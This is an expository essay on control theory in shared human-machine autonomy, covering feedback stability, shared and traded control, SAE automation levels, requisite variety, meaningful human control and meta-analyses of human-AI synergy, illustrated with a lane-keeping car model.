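# Human, machine and environment in autonomous systems: how control theory treats shared autonomy and the handover of authority

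## The control loop and its three parts: machine, operator and environment

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to make a physical system behave in a desired way, usually by measuring what the system does and correcting it. It applies to thermostats, aircraft, robot arms and cars. In many of these systems, a person and a machine now control the same object, together or in turn. For example, a driver and a lane-keeping system can share a steering wheel, and a remote operator and an onboard computer can share an underwater arm. Research on this, called "shared control" or "shared autonomy", goes back more than forty years, and *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it now produces hundreds of new methods a year. The underlying idea of continuous feedback has also spread to AI research. *Physical AI*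 (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines its subject as artificial systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through such feedback.

Some control engineers and systems scientists hold that a machine should not be studied on its own, because its performance depends as much on the operator and the environment as on the machine itself. Judging that claim requires a little control theory, which can be explained with the example of one car on one road.

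### A car in its lane

When a car has to stay in its lane, the car is what engineers call the plant, the physical system under control. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what the car will do next, including its sideways distance from the lane centre, its angle to the road and its speed. An input is anything that acts on the state from outside, such as turning the steering wheel. The output is what the sensors measure, which can be less than the full state (a camera can detect the lane markings but not the grip of the tyres). The controller turns observations into commands, and may be a person, a program or both.

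A driver who planned every turn of the wheel in advance and then drove blindfold would be thrown off course by the first gust of wind. The gust is a disturbance, an influence of the environment that no controller chose. The usual remedy is feedback, in which the measured results of past commands shape the next ones. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. Its great advantage is that the controller can correct an error without identifying its cause. Wind, a rut in the road and a soft tyre all push the car away from the centre of its lane, and the same correction works against each.

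Feedback can also go wrong. A loop is stable if a small deviation dies out and unstable if it grows. Let e(t) be the car's distance from the lane centre in metres at time step t, and let the controller shift the car back at each step by k times the distance it measures. Then

e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t) = (1 − k)·e(t).

This model and its numbers are invented for illustration; a real car has more states. With k = 0.5, a car that starts 1 m off is 0.5 m off after one step and 0.25 m off after two. With k = 1.2, it overshoots to 0.2 m on the other side but settles faster than with k = 0.5. With k = 2.5, it swings from 1 m to −1.5 m to 2.25 m and leaves the road. Any k between 0 and 2 gives a stable loop.

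With a delay of one step, each correction is based on the previous measurement: e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−1). The stable range of k shrinks to values between 0 and 1. The controller with k = 1.2, which worked well without the delay, now produces errors of −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52 and 1.91 m (if the car had already been 1 m off for one step), and the swings keep growing. Human reaction time, computation and radio links all add delay, so it matters a great deal once a person enters the loop or operates the vehicle from far away.

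### One equation with three inputs

When a person and a machine both steer, the loop has this general form:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_h(t), u_m(t), w(t)).

Here x is the state, u_h the human's command, u_m the machine's command and w the influence of the environment. The function f describes the physics of the plant, which turns the present state and these three influences into the next state. *Human-machine Symbiosis* (Inga, Ruess and colleagues, 2021) describes the same structure, with human and machine as two controllers in one feedback system. Both act on the environment at once, and each may also sense the other's effort directly, for instance as a force in the steering wheel.

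The equation shows why neither controller can be judged apart from the other terms. In the simple lane model, a driver or a machine with a k of 1.2 brings the car back quickly when steering alone. If both steer and their commands add up, they correct by 2.4 times the error, and the car goes from 1 m to −1.4 m to 1.96 m to −2.74 m. Testing the driver and the machine separately would reveal no fault. On a slippery road where every steering command has half its usual effect, the combined correction falls to 1.2 times the error and the loop is stable again. The environment's term w can therefore push the car sideways and also change how much effect a command has, which can decide whether the driver and the machine work together.

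The driver and the machine can also have conflicting goals. Suppose the driver wants to give a cyclist 0.6 m of extra room while the machine aims for the lane centre, and each corrects half of the error it measures from its own target. The car settles 0.3 m from the lane centre. The machine's log records a steady tracking error and the cyclist gets half the extra room the driver intended, even though both controllers worked correctly. Inga and colleagues observe that incompatible goals lead to conflicting control outputs and conclude that the designer needs a model of the human's behaviour.

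The human's command can change when engineers swap one machine for another, which the formula partly obscures. *DEV* (Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a framework that treats driver, environment and vehicle as one closed loop, collects findings on this. Some assistance features lighten the driver's workload so much that the driver disengages, while others, such as warnings, can add to it. Drivers also tire on monotonous roads and become overloaded on complex ones. So u_m and w both act on u_h as well as on the car.

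Separate tests are still useful. An engineer can treat the driver's command as another disturbance, put a bound on it, and prove that the machine keeps the car in its lane for every driver who stays within that bound. The proof is sound, but a machine built to this specification resists whatever the driver does, including moving away from the cyclist.

### Who supplies the input, and when

The same equation distinguishes three ways of dividing control. Under manual control, the machine's command is zero and the driver closes the loop. Under shared control, both commands act on the same task at the same time, as when a lane-keeping system applies a light torque to the steering wheel while the driver is turning it. Under traded control, the driver and the machine take turns, and each transfer of authority is a handover. The terms "sharing" and "trading" go back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978),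 *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A computer can reduce the operator's effort or extend the operator's abilities when they share control, and can back up or replace the operator when they trade it.

In supervisory control, the machine closes the loop by itself, and the person sets goals, monitors and occasionally intervenes. For example, an operator might program an underwater arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm grips the nut, turns it and pulls. If the resistance exceeds a set limit, the nut is still on the thread, so the arm goes back and turns it again. The operator can stop the routine but supplies none of the individual movements. Because the fast corrections happen at the arm, a slow communication link delays the operator's orders without making the loop unstable. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators in such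 jobs as having "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

Real vehicles mix these arrangements. A driver can trade speed control to the cruise control while sharing the steering with the car, so the labels describe individual tasks better than whole cars.

A second set of terms, familiar from the debate on autonomous weapons, describes whether the system needs the person. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person does something. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself, but a person can stop it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human involvement. A driver under manual or shared control is in the loop, while a supervisor is on the loop. Under traded control, the driver's position changes at every handover.

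Psychologists use "out of the loop" differently, for an operator who has lost track of what the system is doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined intermediate levels of automation partly as a remedy for this. The same person can be in the loop in one sense and out of it in the other. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) describe humans who are notionally in the loop but out of it in practice.

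### "Shared control" and "shared autonomy"

These two terms have no settled use. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles Theory and Applications* credits Sheridan and Verplank with the definition based on human and machine working on the same task at the same time, and adds that researchers have not standardised it.

Some authors use the term "shared control" more broadly. *Shared-Control Teleoperation Paradigms on a Soft Growing Robot Manipulator* (2021) applies it to the whole spectrum from no robot autonomy to full autonomy. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) counts traded control as one kind of shared control, which is partly justified mathematically. If arbitration, the rule that decides how much each party's command counts, assigns the machine a weight between 0 and 1, then trading is the case where the weight jumps from one end to the other. *Shared Control for Vehicle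 Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) likewise divides shared control into switching and blending, and calls blending the dominant form.

Other work uses the term more narrowly. Inga and colleagues reserve it for continuous physical interaction, with forces that each side can feel. The *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (2022) applies it to remote driving in which the operator steers from a distance and the vehicle overrides only those commands that would cause a collision or take it off the road. The machine then acts as a safety filter and may not intervene for hours.

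Definitions of "shared autonomy" also vary. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) treats the term as a synonym for shared control. Selvaggio, Cognetti and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reserve it for designs that let a robot adapt its own level of autonomy. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies it to any framework that distributes authority between operator and system. *Independence in the Home* (2023), on a robot for a person with quadriplegia, uses "shared control" for a robot that adjusts its autonomy based on how it interprets human intentions, which many others would call shared autonomy.

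In shared control, the human and the machine act on the same task at the same time. In shared autonomy, the machine also estimates the operator's goal and acts on that estimate. A lane-keeping system that always steers towards the centre of the lane does not need to estimate the driver's goal. A system that tries to detect whether the driver means to take the next exit can be more helpful, but it can also misjudge the driver's intention and steer accurately towards the wrong place.

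### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank also produced the best-known general scale of automation, which has ten levels. At the lowest level, the human does everything. At intermediate levels, the computer offers options, recommends one, or acts once the human approves. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts alone, and it also decides whether to tell the human.

The usual scale for road vehicles is J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE International, the vehicle industry's engineering society. It grades automation by who performs the dynamic driving task, the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, points out that this task excludes strategic effort, such as choosing a route. Each automated feature also has an operational design domain, the conditions its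 maker designed it for. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) sets out the levels by who does what, roughly as follows.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
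| 3 | Conditional | System | System | Driver, on request | Limited |
| 4 | High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The important step is from Level 2 to Level 3. At Level 2 the driver must supervise all the time. At Level 3, according to *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), the driver may stop monitoring but must be available when the car issues a request to intervene.

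An SAE level gives little information about the environment. The table's last column describes it in one word, so a slow shuttle on a fenced campus and a taxi in a crowded city can both be Level 4. For this reason, *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) follows the SAE level with codes for the country, the other road users, the type of road and the speed range.

The scale also leaves out the moments when control passes between driver and machine. In the 2016 edition, SAE International excluded momentary safety interventions from driving automation, reasoning that they do not change the driver's role. An emergency brake that overrides the driver for one second therefore leaves the level at 0, even though u_m overrides u_h in the equation during that second. A level also does not describe a whole trip. *Toward AI standardization* (2025) gives the example of a car that runs at Level 3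 on the highway and returns to manual control in town, and finds it unclear who performs which tasks during the change. Canellas and Haga make this criticism most strongly of Level 2, whose definition requires the driver to take over the entire task immediately whenever necessary but does not specify how the design should support the driver in doing so. They add that manufacturers assign a level by design intent and that nobody measures it.

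Canellas and Haga quote SAE International's answer that the levels classify and impose no requirements. Sheridan himself, whom they also cite, wrote in 2018 that levels of automation were never meant to prescribe design. That is a fair defence of the scale as a set of labels, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know whether a particular driver and car can manage the next kilometre.

Halin and colleagues try to supply something for that purpose. They rate on a scale from 0 to 1 how much of the driver's capacity is missing (DID, the driver involvement deficit) and how much of full automation is missing (VED, the vehicle engagement deficit), and then define a cumulative deficit:

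CD = VED + DID − 1.

A negative CD means that the driver and vehicle together have more capacity than the driving task needs, and a positive CD means that they have too little. With invented numbers, a car with VED = 0.4 and a driver with DID = 0.3 give CD = −0.3. If the driver grows drowsy and DID rises to 0.8, CD becomes 0.2, and before then the car should have begun a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually a controlled stop. If the driver stays alert but the car leaves the highway and loses most of its functions, so that VED rises to 0.8, CD is 0.1. The car's SAE level is the same in all three cases.

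So far this is only a proposal, with no working system. The formula holds only for an environment of constant complexity, and Halin and colleagues say that how to measure that complexity is an open question. The formula also assumes perfect cooperation. Adding the two deficits makes sense if each party can do what the other cannot, but in thick fog neither the driver nor the camera can see well, so neither can compensate for the other.

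## The argument that autonomous intelligence needs human, machine and environment together

In the lane example, the driver and the lane-keeping system each worked well alone and became unstable together. From cases like this, some engineers and systems scientists draw the much stronger conclusion that intelligence in the physical world is a property of human, machine and environment together, and that a machine alone can never have enough of it. Parts of the argument come from American psychology, British cybernetics and Chinese systems engineering.

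### Where the idea comes from

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist Licklider predicted a very close coupling between people and electronic computers. He expected people to set the goals, formulate the hypotheses, determine the criteria and evaluate the results. He wanted computers to help people work out what their problem was, fast enough to keep up with events in progress. He gives the example of a commander who tries to direct a battle with the computers of the time. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer. Licklider thought the partnership might end once machines outdid the brain at most of its functions.

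In China, engineers added the environment as a third element. Long Shengzhao founded Man-Machine-Environment System Engineering in 1981, under the direction of Qian Xuesen, who had led the country's early rocket programme. The discipline treats the person, the machine and their surroundings as one system and looks for the best combination of the three. It has roots in space medicine, where the air and temperature in a cabin affect what an astronaut can do.

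Japan and China both ran large projects in the late twentieth century to build intelligent computers. Dai (2004), in *Man-Computer Cooperative Intelligent Science and Intelligent Technology*, recounts that Qian afterwards argued for building systems in which people and computers process information together instead.

Zheng, Liu and Ren (2017) make the strongest version of this argument in *Hybrid-augmented intelligence*. They hold that machines, however intelligent, cannot completely replace people, because human life is so uncertain and its problems are so open-ended. They propose two remedies, keeping a person in the loop and building a model of human cognition into the machine. Wei Liu's book *Integrated Human-Machine Intelligence* belongs to the same line of work.

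Engineers also took up Licklider's word "symbiosis" for machines in close physical contact with their users, such as exoskeletons, but did not agree on what it meant. Inga and colleagues, trying to define it, describe symbiosis as the highest form of physical interaction between human and machine and expect it to perform better than the sum of its parts. Human and machine have equal standing in the task and can swap roles, but the human can still switch the machine off. They reject engineers' tendency to replace the human completely, because the machine's own deficiencies would remain. They also admit that the first machines of this kind are often hard to use, and that the weaknesses of both human and machine then determine how well the system performs.

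Long's discipline is meant to find the best combination of human, machine and environment, and Inga and colleagues describe a goal for designers. Only Zheng and colleagues say outright that machines will always need something human.

### The premises

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Real environments are open, meaning that they produce situations that nobody listed in advance.
2. Every model of such an environment is therefore incomplete.
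3. Humans and machines fail in different situations.
4. So only human and machine together can cope with an open environment.

Environments differ in how open they are. *Autonomy and metrics of autonomy* (Antsaklis, 2020) compares an airport train with a car. The train runs on fixed rails that nobody is likely to cross, and most of the uncertainty comes from the flow of passengers at each station. The car has to deal with traffic lights, drivers who change lanes without warning, pedestrians, and weather that affects both its sensors and its braking distance. Automated trains already run successfully in many airports. The argument is therefore stronger for the car than for the train, where it has little force.

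Incomplete models matter because control depends on models. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem that, under broad conditions, the best and simplest regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They concluded that a brain that regulates successfully for survival must learn by forming models of its environment. But an incomplete model can still be good enough. Antsaklis (2011), in *The Quest for Autonomy Revisited*, notes that engineers routinely design controllers from simple linear models, because feedback tolerates large errors in them. In flight control, for example, engineers design one controller for each operating condition and switch between them on a schedule. The human's model of the world is incomplete too, so the second premise gives no reason to prefer a human to a machine.

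The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver misses 2 hazards in 100 and a machine misses 3 in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss about 6 hazards in 10,000. If they fail in the same conditions, such as fog, both can miss as many as 200 in 10,000. The benefit of having two parties depends on how often they miss the same hazards, which engineers have to measure for each system.

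Even when a human and a machine make different errors, someone has to notice which one is wrong. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for synergy, in which a human and an algorithm together perform better than either alone. The conditions depend on whether either party can identify and correct the other's errors. In seven clinical case studies, synergy could occur even when people tended to trust the machine too much, as long as the human's and machine's errors were sufficiently unrelated.

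The word "only" in the conclusion is harder to defend. A radar and a camera also fail in different situations, and so do two programs written by different teams. If the goal is to combine parties with different weaknesses, a second machine may do as well as a person. The argument also needs the premise that people can handle some situations that no available machine can. That may be true of a particular task in a particular year, but it does not follow from the openness of the environment.

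### Requisite variety

The best-known mathematical support for the argument is the law of requisite variety, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby formulated in the 1950s. "Variety" means the number of different states something can take. Under this law, a regulator needs at least as many different responses as the disturbances demand. *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (Ashby, 1991), a reprint of a 1958 paper, applies the law to large systems.

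Let D be the number of possible disturbances, R the number of responses the regulator has, and O the number of different outcomes. Assume that any single response turns different disturbances into different outcomes. Then

O ≥ D / R.

The proof is by counting. If a regulator has R responses to D disturbances, it must use at least one response for D/R or more disturbances, and by assumption each of those disturbances then leads to a different outcome. To hold the outcome at a single value, the regulator therefore needs at least D responses.

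In an invented example, a gust moves a car sideways by −20, −10, 0, +10 or +20 cm, and a controller then adds a correction to the displacement. A controller with five corrections can return the car to the centre every time, but one with only three can at best limit the outcomes to two. For instance, it can use corrections of −20, 0 and +20 cm to leave the car either at the centre or 10 cm to one side.

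Now suppose a driver and a machine can each correct the car's position by −10, 0 or +10 cm. Either of them alone leaves the car 10 cm off after the strongest gusts. If their corrections add up, they can produce −20, −10, 0, +10 and +20 cm, which is enough to cancel every gust. This is a simple example of the joint system the argument describes. It works only if the driver and the machine can make different corrections. If they always make the same one, the possible totals are −20, 0 and +20 cm, and a gust of 10 cm again leaves an error.

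This calculation does not depend on one of the controllers being human. A second computer with the same three corrections would do as well, and so would a single computer with five corrections. The law requires variety, and a human is one way to supply it. A driver may understand a police officer who waves traffic onto the wrong side of the road, when the car's software has no response. But the same driver may have no useful response to add in a skid that must be corrected within a tenth of a second.

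Engineers can also reduce the number of disturbances. Antsaklis notes that adding structure, such as rails or a restriction to good weather, lets a system achieve more goals. An automated car's operational design domain likewise reduces the environment's variety to what the machine can match.

The law also states only a minimum, and a regulator with enough responses can still choose the wrong one. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that treating it as an empirical truth can make designers overlook options. He may mean that results like the one calculated above follow from an assumption, in this case that one response turns different disturbances into different outcomes. A train on rails violates that assumption, because crosswinds of many strengths all leave it on the track without any steering response.

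A regulator also does not need a complete list of disturbances. According to Psych Safety's *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a summary of Ashby's 1956 book of the same name, Ashby also covered systems that are too large for anyone to specify fully and that people must regulate without knowing them completely. Ashby's own work therefore does not support the conclusion that a machine cannot cope because we cannot model everything.

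### Feedback, and Antsaklis's definition of autonomy

The argument that autonomous intelligence needs human, machine and environment together often combines three claims that need separate evidence: that an autonomous system needs feedback from its environment, that a human must set its goals and bear responsibility for it, and that a human must act in the loop while the system runs.

The claim about feedback is the most secure. In the lane model, let a steady crosswind push the car 1 cm further to the side at every step. Without feedback the error grows by 1 cm each time and reaches 1 m after a hundred steps. With feedback the error follows

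e(t+1) = (1 − k)·e(t) + 1,

and settles at 1/k. With k = 0.5, the car stays 2 cm from the centre for as long as the wind blows. (The numbers are again invented.) Antsaklis explains when feedback would be unnecessary. If engineers knew the plant and all future disturbances completely, they could program every command in advance. Since they never do, some correction from measurement is necessary whenever the errors would matter. But a camera and a computer can provide it, so the claim about feedback concerns the environment and the machine and leaves the human out.

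Antsaklis, a control theorist at the University of Notre Dame, defines a system as autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can achieve all the goals under all the uncertainties without outside intervention. It may use any means, such as sensors, learning or a fixed program. The definition makes autonomy relative, so the same car can be autonomous for keeping its speed on gentle slopes but not for crossing a city.

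He then proposes a measure:

L = M_G × M_U,

where L is the level of autonomy, M_G measures the goals the system achieves and M_U the uncertainties it can handle while achieving them. Suppose that an engineer simply counts both. A car that can keep its lane and its speed (two goals) in spite of wind, slopes and ruts (three uncertainties) has L = 6. If it can also handle rain and worn lane markings, L rises to 10.

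Whether this definition competes with the human-machine-environment view or expresses it depends on where the engineer draws the boundary of the system. Antsaklis allows a human inside the controller. If the boundary encloses both driver and car, the driver's steering is part of the system, and the pair can be fully autonomous in keeping the lane. If the boundary encloses only the car, the same steering counts as outside intervention, and the car is semi-autonomous. An advocate of the joint system can therefore accept the definition and argue that L is larger when the boundary includes a person. Whether it is larger, and by how much, depends on the particular car and driver.

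The measure is less useful than the definition. Antsaklis says the measure of goals should reflect their importance, complexity and number, but he gives no general procedure for combining these. A train that achieves six goals under one uncertainty and a car that achieves one goal under six would both have L = 6, so a buyer could learn very little from the value. He also defines a second version using the outside interventions a system needs, M_I. He takes M_I × M_U to equal 1, which gives L = M_G / M_I. His example is a smart thermostat, which has more autonomy than a simple one because it needs fewer adjustments from the residents. Taken literally, though, this formula gives no finite value for a device that needs no intervention, however trivial its goal.

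### Human goals and responsibility

A controller needs a target before it can correct deviations from it. In the simple lane model, the target is the lane centre because an engineer chose it. Inga and colleagues make the same point about shared control, where a higher level of decision supplies the set-points for the haptic loop below. A machine can derive intermediate goals from a larger one, as a navigation system does when it picks a route to a destination that someone has chosen.

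The debate on "meaningful human control" is about whether a human ought to make that choice and answer for the results. The term comes from the dispute over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 on British weapon systems. By 2014 it had become a central theme in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and writers have since applied it to cars, medicine and other uses of AI.

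The best-known philosophical account is by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts in the environment that bear on those reasons. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

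The car from the first section that resisted its driver's attempt to give a cyclist more room fails the tracking condition. Its controller worked exactly as specified but could not respond to the driver's reason for moving over, so on this account the driver's control was deficient even with both hands on the wheel. The same car can also fail the tracing condition, for example if the manufacturer never told the driver what the system could not do and no engineer took responsibility for the gap.

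Neither condition requires a person to act while the machine runs. *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the wooden spears found at Schöningen in Germany, which are about 300,000 years old. Their users needed to control when and where a spear flew and what it hit, but they couldn't steer it after the throw, so they had to exercise all their control beforehand. The paper also distinguishes effective control from meaningful control, which meets social and ethical standards as well. A drug dealer may control an attack dog effectively, but a police officer's control of a well-trained dog is also meaningful.

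Stock trading is another example. On 6 May 2010, trading programs contributed to a sudden market crash. They acted faster than any person could follow, so requiring a human to approve each trade would have defeated their purpose. Flemisch and colleagues report that extra market regulation followed. This was an attempt to regain control by constraining the programs in advance.

Liu and Xu ask for more than tracking and tracing in dangerous applications. They would let AI act alone in routine tasks, require supervision for tasks of moderate risk, and reserve the final decision for humans in the most serious cases, which they say include surgical robots and autonomous weapons. But if a surgical robot has to stop an instrument within a few milliseconds when a patient moves, waiting for a surgeon's decision would cause the harm that human control is meant to prevent. A surgeon could instead decide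 beforehand when the robot must stop.

Meaningful human control also lacks an agreed definition, as Liu and Xu acknowledge, and it is not part of international humanitarian law. They describe it as more of a philosophy of control than a theory that engineers can apply directly. No instrument measures whether a car tracks its designer's reasons. Still, the case for human goals and responsibility does not depend on how well machines perform. If a machine drove better than any human but nobody answered for its accidents, that would be a moral and legal problem that a better controller would not solve. However, the case for human responsibility does not show that a human would improve the driving.

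### A human in the running loop

Chen, Sun and Wang (2022), in *From Unmanned Systems to Autonomous Intelligent Systems*, by contrast, want systems that can accomplish general-purpose tasks with "no or limited direct human involvement". They describe three stages in the development of unmanned systems. In the first, systems can only do what a program prescribes; in the second, they can sense their surroundings and adjust to them; in the third, they match or surpass people across many tasks.

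They support this with two cases from space. NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars on 18 February 2021, using a landing system that interpreted the terrain and adjusted the trajectory by itself. Nobody could have steered the landing from Earth, because the descent took about seven minutes and a radio signal took longer than that to reach Earth. In December 2020, two robotic spacecraft from China's Chang'e 5 mission docked near the Moon, in the first fully autonomous docking beyond Earth orbit.

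These cases refute the claim that a human must always act in the running loop. Engineers chose the landing site, built the rover and tested it for years, so humans were part of the system. Their work supports the claim about goals and responsibility, but no engineer corrected the descent. A stronger objection is that a machine that handles rocks and wind on Mars may not handle city traffic, where people react to the car and to one another. Driverless taxis, which carry passengers through such traffic with nobody at the wheel, are the more relevant test.

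Chen and colleagues do not claim to have reached their goal. They name full autonomy as one of the main unsolved problems, and the phrase "or limited" leaves room for supervision. They also mention the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car under computer control killed a pedestrian although a safety driver was on board. The crash shows that the machine was not ready and that having a person in the vehicle does not guarantee a better joint system, since people are poor at monitoring machines that rarely require intervention.

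Even Zheng and colleagues do not always put a human in the loop. Their second remedy embeds a model of human cognition in a machine-learning system, which could then run with nobody present. If that worked, it would show that machines need some human abilities, which engineers can supply without involving a person in the system's operation.

### Do combinations outperform their parts?

These cases do not refute a more modest version of the argument, that human and machine together do better than either alone on many tasks. Experiments can test this claim, and the largest body of evidence comes from research on AI advice.

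Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They had registered their plan beforehand, searched three databases, and narrowed 5,126 papers to 74. Each experiment had to report how well the human performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. A g of −0.23 means the combination scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than what it was compared with.

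Augmentation compares a human-AI combination with the human alone. Synergy compares it with whichever of the two does better alone.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all experiments | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
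| Synergy, human better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy, AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. On average, it did worse in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and better in creation tasks, such as writing text. The average gain in creation tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average does not reliably predict any particular case.

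The largest difference depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others that used the same procedure on different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was less accurate than the AI alone. If the errors had been independent, at least one party would have been right about 95% of the time with the birds and 88% with the reviews, so the reviews also offered plenty of room for synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

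Giving a person the final say over an AI can make the decisions less accurate. In an invented example, an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the person corrects 6 of its 10 errors but wrongly overrules it in 8 other cases. Together they get 90 + 6 − 8 = 88 right, which is worse than the AI alone. If the AI improves to 98, the person has only 2 errors left to correct but can still wrongly overrule any of the 98 correct answers. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* also describes a "dominance trap", in which people may intervene less when an algorithm is much stronger than they are, and so stop correcting even the errors they could have caught.

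Two works from 2026 test how well these results hold up. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 studies and found that participants had mostly had no chance to learn. The typical study had one session of 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the studies gave such feedback. Synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, but neither value was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. Synergy was then 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

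Berger and colleagues conclude that the literature underestimates what people and AI can do together. They may be right, but no study in the set varied feedback as an experimental condition, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways. The estimate of 0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. The result is a good reason to run an experiment that varies feedback.

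The other work repeats the meta-analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and select papers and extract the data, and they plan to keep updating the results this way. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was 0.53. Synergy, which they could calculate for only 171 effect sizes, was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18), so the newer and more capable systems did not remove the shortfall. The agents may have missed papers or misread numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the pattern matches what the same researchers had found by hand.

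The 2026 analysis also found more synergy where human and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance, and their average synergy of 0.22 could easily have been chance. The association in the 2026 data is only a correlation, but it fits the premise that humans and machines have different strengths, because dividing the work lets a designer use those strengths without anyone having to judge, case by case, who is right.

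### From decisions to continuous control

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. In shared control, both can act at once. A driver and a lane-keeping system, for example, act on the car at the same time, and the car responds to both. With a safety filter, the machine makes the final decision. The losses in the meta-analysis came largely from people overruling an AI that was better at the task than they were, so they don't show what happens under a different rule of arbitration.

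Continuous signals can also be combined in ways that a choice between two answers cannot. Suppose a driver and a machine each estimate the car's distance from the lane centre with a typical error of 10 cm. If their errors are independent, the average of the two estimates has a typical error of about 7 cm, and nobody has to decide who is right. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is off by about 9.5 cm. If the errors are independent but the driver's typical error is 20 cm and the machine's is 5 cm, a plain average is off by about 10 cm, twice as much as the machine alone. Weighting each estimate by its precision reduces the error to 4.9 cm, barely better than the machine alone. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the main finding of the meta-analysis that when one party is much better, a careless combination does harm and even the best one gains little. Berger and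 colleagues note that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent human and AI judgments statistically, but less well understood when people interact with the AI's output.

Control loops carry a danger that labelling pictures does not, because a steering command changes the state from which both parties act next, while a wrong label leaves the next picture unchanged. In the lane example, the driver and the machine had equally good judgment but lost stability because their corrections added up, a problem that would not have shown up in an experiment on advice.

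A control loop that runs continuously gives its operator frequent feedback. A driver who turns the wheel sees and feels the result almost at once, hundreds of times in an hour. If Berger and colleagues are right about learning, operators should become good at working with a machine whose behaviour they can observe this way. But a driver may use a system for years without meeting the rare situation in which it fails, and so never learn to recognise it. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and others (2025), closer to control than most, in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a dynamic control task. Such an explanation might give operators some of the knowledge they would otherwise gain too late from experience.

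The meta-analyses also leave out the tasks for which shared control is most obviously useful. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments in which both the human and the AI could perform the task alone, and they point out that some tasks require both. A person with quadriplegia who directs a robot arm cannot pick up a cup unaided, and the arm cannot select the cup the person wants without direction, so their joint performance cannot be compared with that of the better one working alone.

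Average performance may be the wrong quantity to compare. Suppose a machine alone keeps a car an average of 10 cm from the lane centre and leaves the lane once in 10,000 km. With a driver sharing control, the average distance rises to 15 cm, but the car leaves the lane only once in 50,000 km. Measured by average tracking error, the combination fails to achieve synergy, although most passengers would prefer it. A driver could also improve the average but cause an occasional disaster. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to observe rare failures, and an experiment with 30 trials will seldom contain one.

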